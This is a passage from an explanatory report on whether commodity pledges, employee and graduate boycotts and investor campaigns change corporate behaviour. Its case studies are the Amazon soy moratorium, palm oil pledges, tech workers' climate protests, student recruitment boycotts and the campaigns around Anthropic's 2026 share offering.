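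This is good evidence that soy farmers stopped planting on fresh clearings, but it doesn't measure how much forest the moratorium saved. Farmers might have planted soy on old pasture while someone else cleared the forest. The government had also started a crackdown in 2004, with new reserves, higher fines and sanctions on the municipalities with the most clearing. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,500 in 2012, and the decline began before the traders made their pledge.

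In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (2020), Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues separated the two causes using the difference between two boundaries. The moratorium applied only to the Amazon biome, an area defined by its natural vegetation. The government's crackdown covered the Legal Amazon, an administrative region that also includes part of the Cerrado. Forests on either side of the biome's edge therefore came under the same federal plan, and often the same state government, but the moratorium covered only one side. The researchers placed a point every two kilometres across the region and used satellite maps to find whether and when people cleared the forest there between 2002 and 2016.

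On land suitable for soy, clearing in the Amazon fell from 3.2 percent of the forest a year before the moratorium to 1.1 percent afterwards. In the part of the Cerrado under the same government plan, it fell from 2.7 to about 1.3 percent. After adjusting for other differences between the two areas, Heilmayr and colleagues estimated that clearing fell 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon.

Some of that extra fall might still be the government's doing, if officials enforced the law more strictly in the rainforest than in the savanna. But stricter enforcement should also have reduced clearing on land where soy won't grow. There, clearing fell by only 0.13 points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. The calculation is:

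effect of the moratorium = extra fall on soy land − extra fall on other land

These figures give an effect of 0.57 points. A fuller model that estimates everything at once gives 0.66 points, with a margin of error of 0.32. By that estimate, the moratorium reduced clearing on soy-suitable land by 35 percent and had saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest by 2016, about the size of Kuwait. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the estimate.

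If the government punished soy farmers more harshly than ranchers, and did so mainly on the rainforest side of the line, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of that enforcement to the moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues tested for this by adding specific policies to the model, including the blacklist of municipalities and a central bank rule that denied credit to farmers who broke forest laws, and the estimate held up.

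The moratorium explains only about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on soy-suitable land between 2002 and 2016. It also depended on the government. In Mato Grosso and Pará, clearing did not fall significantly where the working group did no monitoring and farms were not on the public registry. The registry alone had no clear effect. Where the moratorium, the monitoring and the registry all applied, clearing fell by 1.53 points. The traders punished violations, but they relied on satellite data and property records that the government had paid for.

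### Where the clearing went

Some of the clearing may simply have moved to places the moratorium did not cover. Researchers measure this leakage as a rate:

leakage rate = clearing that moves elsewhere ÷ clearing avoided where the promise applies

Whether a pledge reduces clearing depends heavily on how many buyers join. Suppose a district grows 100,000 tonnes of soy a year, 20,000 of them on newly cleared land. If traders who buy half the crop refuse soy from new land, the other traders can take all 20,000 tonnes while the first group buys more from older fields, so nobody has a reason to clear less. If the traders who refuse buy 90 percent of the crop, the others can take only 10,000 tonnes from new land and can demand a lower price for it, which makes clearing forest for soy a bad investment.

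The Cerrado was the most obvious place for soy farmers to go. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this move near the boundary, where clearing on soy land rose no faster than it did farther away. But if the moratorium raised soy prices a little, farmers everywhere would have had more reason to clear land, and a comparison of near and far places would not show that effect.

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated such effects by simulating world farm trade from 2011 to 2016 with and without the moratorium. In the model, the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing in the areas it covered, but 53 percent of that reappeared elsewhere in Brazil. Only about 3 percent moved abroad, mainly because American farmers grew the missing soy on existing farmland. If the same rates held for the whole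 decade, the 18,000 square kilometres would shrink to about 8,000. These results depend on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, while the satellite comparison uses what farmers actually did but doesn't cover the whole country. The moratorium probably saved much less forest than the headline figure suggests, but still a lot.

Clearing could also have continued through cattle ranching. Much of the new soy was planted on old pasture, and the ranchers who sold that land could have cleared more forest elsewhere. On the other hand, people who cleared forest hoping to sell to soy farmers had lost their best customers. When Heilmayr and colleagues looked only at land that had not become soy by 2017, they found no significant increase in clearing, so the loss of these buyers seems to have reduced clearing at least as much as displaced ranching increased it.

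The meat industry had its own, less successful agreement, which Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015) says was modelled on the soy one. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, meatpackers began to monitor the ranches that sold to them, and those ranches cleared less forest. But many calves spend time on other ranches first. Ranchers who had cleared forest sold their cattle to ranchers who hadn't, and those ranchers sold them to the meatpackers, so overall deforestation hardly changed.

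Soy traders had a milder version of the same problem, since they buy some of their soy through intermediaries. Only 45 percent of the traders wrote the moratorium's terms into their contracts with these suppliers. In 2018 farmers grew 882 square kilometres of soy on land cleared after the cut-off date, equal to just under 5 percent of the deforestation in the monitored area.

### Why the traders left

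Under the Forest Code, a farmer in the Amazon must preserve 80 percent of his land and may clear the rest. The moratorium ruled out soy grown on any newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. In 2019 Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, and members of President Jair Bolsonaro's government called the moratorium an undemocratic breach of the code by multinational corporations. They had a point about democracy, since a few grain companies had in effect overridden a rule that Congress had made.

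The growers' claim that the pact cost them a lot of money is weaker. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area it covered. Soy farms in the Amazon had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that their owners could legally clear, less than 1 percent of the area already under soy. Rausch and colleagues suspect that part of the opposition came from people who profit when the frontier moves, such as land speculators. Their team includes staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which both sat on the working group, so it is not neutral, but bias would not easily explain the land figures.

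The growers and their allies in Brazil's Congress complained to CADE, the country's competition authority, that the pact was a collective boycott by buyers. American officials had made much the same argument against the banks' climate alliance. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against about 30 companies and two trade associations and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. A federal court blocked the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, froze all the cases.

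Mato Grosso had meanwhile passed a law, in force from 1 January 2026, that took tax breaks away from companies that joined such agreements. Four days later ABIOVE, the association of soy processors and traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium, and Bunge, Cargill and the Brazilian trader Amaggi left with it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Cargill's *The Soy Moratorium* had earlier praised ten years of progress under the pact. The competition case had threatened the traders for months, but they left when staying meant losing their tax breaks.

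On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but it also upheld the state tax laws, as reported in Associated Press' *Court deals major blow to Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). CADE then dropped its case without deciding whether the moratorium had harmed competition. On 7 October it rejected a last appeal from the Mato Grosso growers, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Lefosse. The traders can therefore revive the moratorium, but Mato Grosso can use its tax laws against them if they do. ABIOVE now talks about the moratorium in the past tense, and the Mato Grosso growers have promised to fight any replacement.

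Most of the companies that left still have their own policies against deforestation. European buyers want such policies, and a European Union law will eventually require them. But Tiago Reis of WWF Brazil, a co-author of the 2026 study, expects the market to split. He told Superinteressante, in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, that about 15 percent of Brazil's soy would go to the EU free of deforestation, while the rest would go unchecked to Brazilian and Asian buyers. In the district example, this would be like traders who buy only 15 percent of the crop refusing soy from new land.

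It is too early to see the effect on the forest. Rausch and colleagues forecast 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over ten years, plus or minus about half, which is roughly 17 percent of what the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. They assume that ending the moratorium will undo about as much as it achieved. A Brazilian research institute forecast that deforestation could increase by up to 30 percent by 2045. In the Associated Press article *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*, an Environment Ministry official disputed that figure and expected deforestation to keep falling, though more slowly, if the government keeps enforcing the law. Deforestation has fallen to its lowest level in ten years under President Lula. If it stays low without the moratorium, the state will deserve more credit for the earlier reductions than Heilmayr and colleagues gave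 it, but a change of government could make that comparison hard to interpret.

### The palm oil pledges

Palm oil goes into soap, biscuits and fuel, and Indonesia produces about half of the world's supply. The first companies pledged in 2011 and 2012 to stop clearing forest for it. Wilmar, a Singapore company and the largest trader, followed in December 2013, and most of the other big groups had joined by the end of 2014. Almost 300 companies have now made such commitments, and these companies refine about 83 percent of Southeast Asia's palm oil, according to *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes*. The soy traders had nearly the same coverage.

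Checking was much harder, because each company made its own pledge and had to trace its own suppliers. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, mapped the route from 2,644 concessions (areas of land licensed for plantations) through 1,222 mills to 75 refineries. The average refining company bought from 138 mills and had only a 47 percent chance of still buying from a given mill a year later.

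Researchers compared palm oil concessions whose mills belonged to companies with a pledge and those whose mills belonged to companies without one. Clearing fell sharply in both groups. The table shows these results beside those for soy.

| Where | Promise? | Forest cleared each year, before | Forest cleared each year, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy land in the Amazon | Yes | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Soy land in the nearby Cerrado | No | 2.7% | 1.3% |
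| Indonesian palm concessions | Yes | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Indonesian palm concessions | No | 7.1% | 0.6% |

The companies could truthfully say that their suppliers had almost stopped clearing forest. But other suppliers had too, so Stigler and colleagues conclude that the pledges made no difference.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Stigler and colleagues estimate that the pledges reduced clearing by 0.12 points a year, with a standard error of 0.67, so the data can't rule out a reduction as large as the soy moratorium's. Growers without a pledge may also have held back because they wanted to keep selling to refiners who had one, in which case the pledges affected both groups. Stigler and colleagues also tried control groups that were less exposed to committed buyers, and the results either confirmed the original finding or were inconclusive.

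There are good reasons to expect the pledges to have had a small effect, though. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the concessions, whether or not they later came under a pledge. Palm oil prices were also much lower in 2018–2020 than before 2012. *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion* (Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) found that when the price fell by 1 percent, companies planted about 1.1 percent less new land and forest loss fell by about 0.7 percent. New planting peaked in 2009 and 2012, before most companies had made pledges. Prices can't be the whole explanation, because by this estimate even a 40 percent drop in price would cut new planting by less than half, while clearing on the concessions fell by over 90 percent.

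The Indonesian government also stopped issuing licences for new plantations in primary forest and on peat in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016, and issued no new palm oil permits from 2018 to 2021. Critics point to loopholes and poor enforcement, and researchers doubt that the 2011 rule did much. The licensing rules can't explain much of the fall in the table, because they applied to new concessions and the study covers only existing ones.

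Palm oil prices began to rise again in 2021, but forest clearing did not increase in the next year. The pledges may finally be working, or companies that had stopped clearing may just need time and money to start again. A few more years of high prices would be the first serious test of the pledges.

Certification has a longer record. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which certifies about a fifth of the world's supply, has banned the clearing of especially valuable forest since 2005 and adopted strict rules against deforestation in late 2018. Studies cited by Stigler and colleagues found that certified plantations cleared less forest. But most of them had little forest left, because certification was cheapest for such growers, and the clearing moved to land outside the official forest zone.

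### When a joint promise works

The soy moratorium, the meatpackers' agreement and the palm oil pledges all covered a large part of their markets, but only the soy moratorium clearly reduced deforestation. Soy traders made their promise while farmers were still clearing forest fast, so there was a lot of clearing to prevent. By the time the palm oil pledges took full effect, there was little forest left to clear and little profit in clearing it.

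The soy traders also shared one rule and one list. A soy field doesn't move, so the working group could spot it on satellite maps and look up its owner in the land registry. A rancher with illegally cleared land, by contrast, could pass his cattle through a neighbor's ranch, and a palm grower could switch mills. Campaigners helped run the checks, so traders could not easily declare themselves compliant. Farmers could follow the rule and still expand because there was plenty of old pasture.

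Researchers have tested only some of this. Heilmayr and colleagues could measure the effect of monitoring and the land registry because only some areas had them. Nobody can do the same for the number of buyers or the supply of old pasture, since there is only one soy moratorium to study. The claim that wide coverage matters rests mainly on reasoning like the district example, though the leakage figures are consistent with it.

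Rausch and colleagues want to save the monitoring even if the pact is over. A 2023 decree already allows the Environment Ministry to publish a list of farms with no clearing since 2008, which any buyer could use. It would replace the traders' shared list but wouldn't get them all to refuse soy from land cleared since 2008, because a trader that does so may still lose its tax breaks in Mato Grosso. The traders joined in 2006 because McDonald's and other customers made it worthwhile. To bring them back, buyers in Europe and China would have to make refusing that soy worth more to the traders than the tax breaks.

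## Can employees and graduates change an industry by protesting or refusing to work for it?

A company can take years to replace its best engineers, whereas a soy trader may replace a lost European customer with an Asian one within weeks. Broccardo and colleagues therefore expected that refusing to work for a company might achieve more than selling its shares. Since 2018, technology workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have pressed their employers over climate change and won some promises. Students in several countries have threatened not to work for polluters, but there is little sign so far that this has made it harder for oil companies to hire.

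### When workers have power

A resignation hurts a company most when few people could do the job and a new employee needs a long time to learn it. This was true of software engineers in 2019. Petroleum engineers, who plan and run oil wells, are also slow to replace. It takes four to five years to train one, according to JPT, an oil industry magazine.

Workers can also embarrass a company. Reporters tend to take an insider's complaint seriously, and insiders know things that other campaigners don't. A broker's employee leaked invoices that showed opponents of the Adani mine who insured it.

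Suppose a software company would lose $30 million in profit by giving up its oil customers, and 2,000 of its engineers sign a letter asking it to. If each engineer costs $200,000 to replace, counting recruitment and lost work, the company should give in if it expects more than 150 of them to quit. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, so managers have to guess whether the true number is 20 or 400. But if the company already plans to cut 500 jobs, even 400 resignations would cost it almost nothing and may save some severance pay.

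### Amazon

The climate campaign at Amazon began with a shareholder resolution. Amazon pays many of its staff partly in shares, and in December 2018, 28 current and former employees co-filed the resolution, according to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Thousands of Amazon Employees Sign Open Letter Asking for a Company-Wide Plan*. They wanted the company to report how it would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for disruption from climate change.

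In April 2019 the group published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, and the board. The Seattle news site GeekWire reported that more than 3,500 employees signed it in under 48 hours, and that the number had passed 7,600 before the annual meeting. Emily Cunningham, a designer who helped organise the letter, told the site that she knew of no other company where this had happened. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company already had over 200 scientists, engineers and designers working on such problems and a long-term commitment to renewable energy. The board opposed the resolution, which won about 30 percent of the vote that May.

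The group then called a walkout for 20 September 2019, the day of a worldwide climate strike, and well over a thousand employees promised to join. They asked Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, end its custom contracts with oil and gas companies, and stop funding politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change. On 19 September, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, which commits Amazon to net zero emissions by 2040. He also said Amazon would order 100,000 electric delivery vans and keep selling its technology to oil companies.

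The walkout probably affected the date of the announcement more than its content. The group had announced the walkout only about ten days earlier, which was too little time to arrange an order for 100,000 vans. Amazon had also promised in February to make half its deliveries carbon neutral by 2030. But the resolution was already two months old in February, so the employees may have influenced the plans from the start.

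In January 2020 more than 300 employees criticised Amazon's climate record in a blog post, signing with their names and job titles despite a company policy that they said put their jobs at risk. That April, Amazon fired Cunningham and Maren Costa, another leader of the group, after they had spoken up for warehouse workers during the pandemic. Amazon said the two had repeatedly broken its internal rules. Tim Bray, a vice-president and well-known engineer, resigned in protest. In 2021 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, found the firings illegal. Amazon settled that September, paying the two women their lost wages and agreeing to tell its staff that it can't fire people for organising.

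The law therefore gave them some redress, but it took almost a year and a half, and by then the group had lost two of its leaders. Their dismissal shows that protest is riskier for employees, who may lose their income, than for shareholders, who keep their shares.

Amazon's emissions in 2025 were 58 percent higher than in 2019, the year of the pledge, according to Trellis, a news site about business and the environment. They were 64.4 million tonnes in 2023 and 68.3 million in 2024, according to Halverson's *Amazon’s carbon emissions jump as AI push tests company’s climate pledge*. In 2025 they reached nearly 80.9 million, slightly more than New Zealand's. Amazon calls this a rise of 16 percent, which implies it has since revised its 2024 figure upwards. Emissions from purchased electricity rose 34 percent in 2025 because of data centres.

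Amazon emitted 38 percent less carbon dioxide per dollar of sales in 2025 than in 2019 (1.58 ÷ 2.56 = 0.62), because its revenue grew 156 percent while its emissions grew 58 percent, according to ESG Post's *Amazon reports emissions rise despite carbon efficiency gains*. Its emissions might have grown even faster without the pledge, but we can't check that. Comparing Amazon with Google and Microsoft helps little, because they had made climate promises too. Their emissions also rose in 2025, by 18 percent and 25 percent, according to Supply Chain Dive.

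In November 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published another open letter, accusing the company of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". They asked Amazon to power all its data centres with local renewable energy and to give staff more of a say in how it uses AI. Over 1,000 of Amazon's about 1.53 million employees signed. More than 2,400 people at Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft also supported the letter, according to Business Today's *'Our jobs and the Earth are at risk'* (2025). Technology workers have protested separately over AI safety and military contracts.

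The 2025 signatories stayed anonymous, unlike those in 2019, who were eight times as numerous. Amazon had announced 14,000 office job cuts a month before the 2025 letter, and the signatories said it was reducing its workforce to pay for AI. Like the software company that wants to lose 500 engineers, Amazon had little to fear from resignations. Members of the group were still speaking out in June 2026, but their bargaining power had fallen at the time when the company's emissions were growing fastest.

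### Google and Microsoft

The first demand at Amazon, a climate target, concerned the company's own emissions. Technology workers found the second, which concerned its customers, much harder to win. Cloud companies help oil producers analyse surveys of underground rock, find deposits and run wells with fewer people. By October 2019, staff and outside campaigners had pushed Amazon, Microsoft and Google into making emissions promises, but all three were still expanding their oil business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tech’s eco-pledges aren’t slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019).

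In 2018 Google announced plans to become a major supplier to the oil industry. In November 2019 more than a thousand of its employees signed a letter asking it to drop oil industry customers. In May 2020 Greenpeace published a report on 14 contracts between the three technology companies and major oil firms. Google responded that it would no longer build custom AI tools to help companies extract oil and gas (O'Brien, 2020, *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*).

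Greenpeace applauded the decision, but Google had already described this policy in an interview weeks before the report came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google will longer build AI tools for oil and gas extraction* (2020). So the report made the promise public but probably did not cause it. The earlier letter from employees may have caused it, although Google also had a commercial reason to give up this work, since oil and gas companies had paid its cloud business about $65 million in 2019, less than 1 percent of its revenue. The whole oil and gas industry expected to spend $1.3 billion on cloud computing the next year.

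Google also gave up only part of that $65 million. It honoured its existing contracts and kept selling ordinary computing to oil companies, which could use it to run AI tools bought elsewhere. Oil producers that wanted custom tools could go to Microsoft or Amazon.

Microsoft had far more oil and gas business to lose, with nearly 60 percent of the industry's cloud contracts, according to a 2022 study cited in a shareholder proposal. In September 2019, its employees wrote to management asking for zero emissions by 2030, no contracts to speed up oil and gas extraction, and no money for lobbyists who deny climate change, according to WinBuzzer (2019). At an all-staff meeting that month, an employee asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether it was ethical to sell cloud services to fossil fuel companies. Nadella defended the sales both then and a month later, arguing that the world can't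 stop producing oil overnight and that Microsoft could help oil companies move to clean energy.

Two Microsoft managers, Holly and Will Alpine, kept trying to change the company from inside. Holly Alpine had brought nearly 10,000 employees into a network for making their work more sustainable, according to the climate newsletter Heated. In 2021 the couple sent Microsoft's leaders an eight-page memo on its oil contracts, but the company kept signing them. By 2024 it had announced dozens of new oil and gas deals in seven years, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft Employees Pressured the Company Over Its Oil Industry Ties*, which cites an investigation by the magazine Grist. One account manager resigned after almost ten years when a colleague boasted online that Microsoft was "unlocking previously inaccessible reserves".

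Holly Alpine also resigned. She spoke on the record to Grist, which also received internal documents from current and former employees. That September she wrote in Fortune (2024) that internal pressure alone would not change the company's incentives, and that the public and shareholders needed to know what it was doing. In June 2025 the Alpines had a shareholder proposal filed in their names. It won 8.8 percent of the vote, less than a third of the share Amazon employees had won for their proposal in 2019, when fund managers were more willing to support climate proposals.

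| | What the company promised | What it kept doing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero emissions by 2040 | Selling cloud services and AI to oil producers, while its own emissions grew |
| Google | No new custom AI for extracting oil and gas | Existing contracts, and ordinary cloud services for oil companies |
| Microsoft | To remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Signing new deals with oil and gas producers |

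Baron and Diermeier's model predicts most of the results in this table. The company with the smallest oil business gave some of it up, and the company with the largest gave up none. The Alpines' side argues that Microsoft's sales to oil companies matter more than its offices and data centres. The proposal cites estimates that just two of the oil contracts caused more emissions than the whole company. That comparison counts all the extra oil the contracts made possible, though some of it would have come from other wells if Microsoft had refused. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the employees won promises about the smaller source of emissions.

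### Pledges to turn down jobs

Students have tried to use their bargaining power before they take a job. In 2018 students at some of France's most selective universities, including the engineering school Polytechnique and the business school HEC, launched a manifesto for an "ecological awakening". One of the HEC students explained in the school's magazine, HEC Stories, that the manifesto was meant to tell companies that graduates of prestigious schools would not work for them if they ignored the environment. Over 33,000 people have signed the manifesto.

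Delozière, Le Lann and colleagues sent the signatories a questionnaire in 2019 for *Refuser de travailler pour les entreprises polluantes* ("Refusing to work for polluting companies", 2021). About a tenth replied, and 2,405 completed it. Of those, 86 percent said they were ready to give up a job that harmed the environment. The people who replied were probably the most committed, so the figure for all signatories is likely to be lower.

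The organisers had concentrated on elite students because companies compete to hire them. But Delozière and colleagues found that bargaining power had little to do with whether signatories wanted to choose an employer on environmental grounds. Of those who expected trouble finding a job, 51 percent wanted to do so, compared with 45 percent of those who expected to find one easily. Many business students cared more about pay. The most committed signatories tended to avoid big companies altogether and look for work in sectors such as public service.

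This limits the threat's effect. An oil company loses a recruit only when a student who would otherwise have accepted its offer turns it down, and those students seem to be the least committed to the cause.

The organisers did not run a strict boycott either. They questioned executives of large companies, published the answers and sent signatories estimates of the companies' emissions. The only companies they criticised by name were those that would not answer. In April 2022 eight graduates of AgroParisTech, an agricultural and environmental engineering school, used their degree ceremony to urge others to "desert" destructive jobs. Graduates of other elite schools followed with similar speeches.

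British campaigners have instead tried to limit recruiters' access to students. In 2021 the student charity People & Planet began Fossil Free Careers, which asks university careers services to form no new relationships with oil, gas and mining companies and to let existing ones end. The campaign targets 250 companies. At least 18 students' unions, the National Union of Students and the main university staff union have backed it.

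Birkbeck became the first university to adopt such a policy in 2022. HEPI's *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution* sets out the campaign's argument that a university that won't invest in an industry shouldn't help it recruit. Seven universities had agreed by November 2023 and ten by December 2024. A year later the number was 18, or 12 percent of the sector, according to People & Planet's *Manchester Metropolitan University Tops Ranking of 147 UK Universities* (2025). It also reported that 79 percent of British universities had promised to exclude fossil fuel companies from their investments, though only 6 percent could show that they had done so.

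Universities may find it easier to give up shares than recruiters because students rarely notice who owns the shares, while some of them want the jobs. Swansea University made this kind of argument when it reversed its policy. *Students horrified by uni oil and arms collab* (Montague, 2026) reports that Swansea adopted the policy in 2023, after an 18-month campaign by students and staff, and stopped excluding fossil fuel, mining and arms companies in 2026. A spokesperson said that the university was committed to impartial careers advice. Swansea had just joined an alliance of universities that promise to promote careers in defence, so the arms industry may have mattered more than oil in the decision. It still excludes tobacco companies, on the grounds that the Welsh government wants a smoke-free Wales. If no other university has joined or left since December 2025, Swansea's reversal leaves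 17 universities with the policy.

In January 2020, law students at Harvard disrupted a recruiting reception given by Paul, Weiss, a New York law firm that was defending ExxonMobil in climate lawsuits. Protests followed at Yale and other law schools, and hundreds of students promised not to work for the firm until it dropped Exxon. The organisers had targeted a firm that served the oil industry and depended on top graduates, as the campaigners against banks might have done. But the firm did not drop Exxon, which was a valuable client, and it could still hire students who hadn't signed.

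The campaign led to a national group that grades large law firms on their climate work. In March 2023 more than a hundred practising lawyers in England pledged not to act for new fossil fuel projects or prosecute peaceful climate protesters. The barristers among them risked disciplinary action, because their professional rules generally require them to accept any client in their field who can pay. They therefore risked more than students who sign a pledge, but a hundred or so lawyers are far too few to prevent oil companies from finding legal representation.

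### Does a bad name raise the wage bill?

A company that graduates avoid should have to pay more to attract them, just as a company that investors avoid should have to offer a higher return. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2021), Krueger, Metzger and Wu found in Swedish employment records that people in environmentally cleaner sectors earned roughly a tenth less than similar workers elsewhere. The gap was larger among highly skilled workers. Krueger, Metzger and Wu think such workers accept lower pay in return for cleaner work. Dirty sectors may also pay more because the work is unpleasant or profits are high.

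Hedblom, Hickman and List tested the effect of reputation more directly in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They set up a real company and advertised its jobs in different ways. Describing the work as socially useful raised the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as they estimated a 36 percent increase in wages would have. This is good evidence that applicants care what a company does. But the jobs were short-term office work, and the experiment didn't test whether a bad cause puts applicants off.

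In 2023 the average petroleum engineering graduate earned 40 percent more than a computer science graduate, according to Business Insider (2023), yet the number of petroleum engineering students had fallen by three-quarters since 2014. Oil companies may pay some of that premium to make up for their bad reputation. But they would have to pay extra even with a good one, because they send engineers to remote places and lay many off whenever the oil price drops.

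Large oil companies can easily afford to pay graduates more. ExxonMobil's profits in 2026 come to about $5 million an hour. If its reputation forced it to pay an extra $20,000 a year to each of 500 new graduates, the cost would be $10 million a year, or about two hours' profit. A steelmaker or a coal company with thin margins would feel the cost more. Graduates could restrain a large oil company only if so few were willing to work for it that it could not hire enough at any reasonable salary.

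### Petroleum engineers and the oil price

At first sight this seems to have happened. In an annual survey, American and other universities expected 660 petroleum engineering graduates in 2024, down from 2,615 in 2017, according to JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs*. Lloyd Heinze, the Texas Tech University professor who ran the survey, predicted 572 for 2025.

But enrollment in petroleum engineering began falling before the boycotts. The number of American undergraduates in the subject dropped from 8,712 in autumn 2016 to 6,263 a year later, according to JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs*, and the French students did not publish their manifesto until 2018. Enrollment had a similar boom and bust in the 1980s, when no one was campaigning about the climate.

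Heinze and his co-authors found that enrolment follows oil and gas prices by about two and a half years. Students choose their subject when they hear that older students are getting jobs, which happens some time after prices recover. The table compares the oil price with enrolment two to three years later and with how far the boycotts had spread by then.

| Oil price (Brent crude) | Petroleum engineering students two to three years later | Boycotts by then |
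|---|---|---|
| Fell from over $100 in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016 | American undergraduates fell 28 percent in the year to autumn 2017 | None |
| Averaged $42 in 2020 | 535 first-year students at 22 universities in 2022 | The French manifesto and the first British universities |
| Averaged $100 in 2022 | 745 first-year students at the same universities in 2024 | Ten British universities |

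More universities joined the boycotts after 2022, but first-year numbers rose by 39 percent in two years, according to Hart Energy, an oil industry publisher. This suggests the boycotts were not the main cause of the earlier fall. The oil price explains both the fall and the recovery.

The Wall Street Journal reached a different conclusion in 2023. According to EnergyCapital HTX, it reported that enrolment had stopped following the oil price because students worried that the move to clean energy would cost them their jobs. Prices had recovered by 2022 while enrolment was still falling. But with a delay of two and a half years, enrolment should have recovered in about 2024, and it did. The students' worry may still be keeping numbers down. It is a worry about job security, not a moral refusal, although campaigners who persuade people that oil has no future contribute to it.

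These figures can't rule out a smaller effect from the boycotts. They come mostly from universities in the United States and the Middle East, while the students who signed pledges and the universities that turned recruiters away are mostly in France and Britain. Oil companies also hire chemical engineers, programmers and accountants, whom Heinze doesn't count. A better test would check whether the number of graduates joining oil companies fell more at the 18 British universities after their policies began than at similar universities that still welcome recruiters.

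JPT reported in *US Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates Keep Falling* that oil executives were not yet complaining about the shrinking classes. Because of the shortage, most of the remaining graduates had jobs before they finished their degrees, and some had several offers, which persuaded more students to enrol.

The recruits may also be coming from different places. The University of Texas Permian Basin, in the middle of the country's largest oilfield, now teaches more petroleum engineering students than the University of Oklahoma or Louisiana State University. Many of its students grew up around the oil business, and many work in it while they study. Ahmed Kamel, who coordinates the department, said oil companies want to hire local people because they stay.

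## Can investors, cloud partners and insurers restrain AI companies?

Large oil companies can pay for most of their drilling out of profits, so investors who avoid their shares have little influence over them. Frontier AI companies still depend on outside money. Anthropic took in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, and plans to spend about $900 billion on computing by 2045. To help pay for this, it held an initial public offering (IPO) in November, selling shares to the public for the first time.

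Unlike a trade between investors, this sale raised money for Anthropic. The company issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares on sale, so each dollar off the share price would have cost it almost $1 billion. Campaigners against the company therefore had a better opportunity than fossil fuel divestment usually offers.

### Asking Anthropic to wait

In May 2026 the comptrollers (chief financial officers) of New York City and New York State and the head of California's main public pension fund objected to the voting rights planned for the share offering of SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI models. Their funds held more than $1 trillion in assets, according to *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (New York City Comptroller, 2026). A larger group, with officials from Illinois, Oregon and Connecticut, made similar complaints in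 June (Comptroller of Maryland, 2026). SpaceX still listed its shares on 12 June, with its founder, Elon Musk, in control.

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, tried again with Anthropic. In a letter that became public on 15 October, he urged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pause the company's IPO until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine argued that Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down, should apply the same caution to the timing of the IPO. The city's pension funds had only $7 million in Anthropic, through private equity holdings, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

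On 21 October, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, which were underwriting the offering, to postpone it. On 10 November, the day Anthropic planned to start marketing the shares, the group urged prospective investors to be cautious. These dates come from SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its campaigns in the industry.

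In the week of the offering, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. They included Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award, and the physicist Max Tegmark. According to UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*, they accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it, and of weakening its safety commitments.

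### Six times as many orders as shares

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 18 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, after planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The shares closed their first day up 17 percent at $97.17, then fell 8.5 percent the next day to about $89. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and near the Nasdaq exchange in New York, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

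Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling in its IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Around half of the institutions that applied got none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If four-fifths of the orders had been withdrawn, the rest would still have covered every share. Investors who expect only part of their order often ask for more than they want, so real demand was probably lower, but campaigners would still have needed to put off a very large number of buyers.

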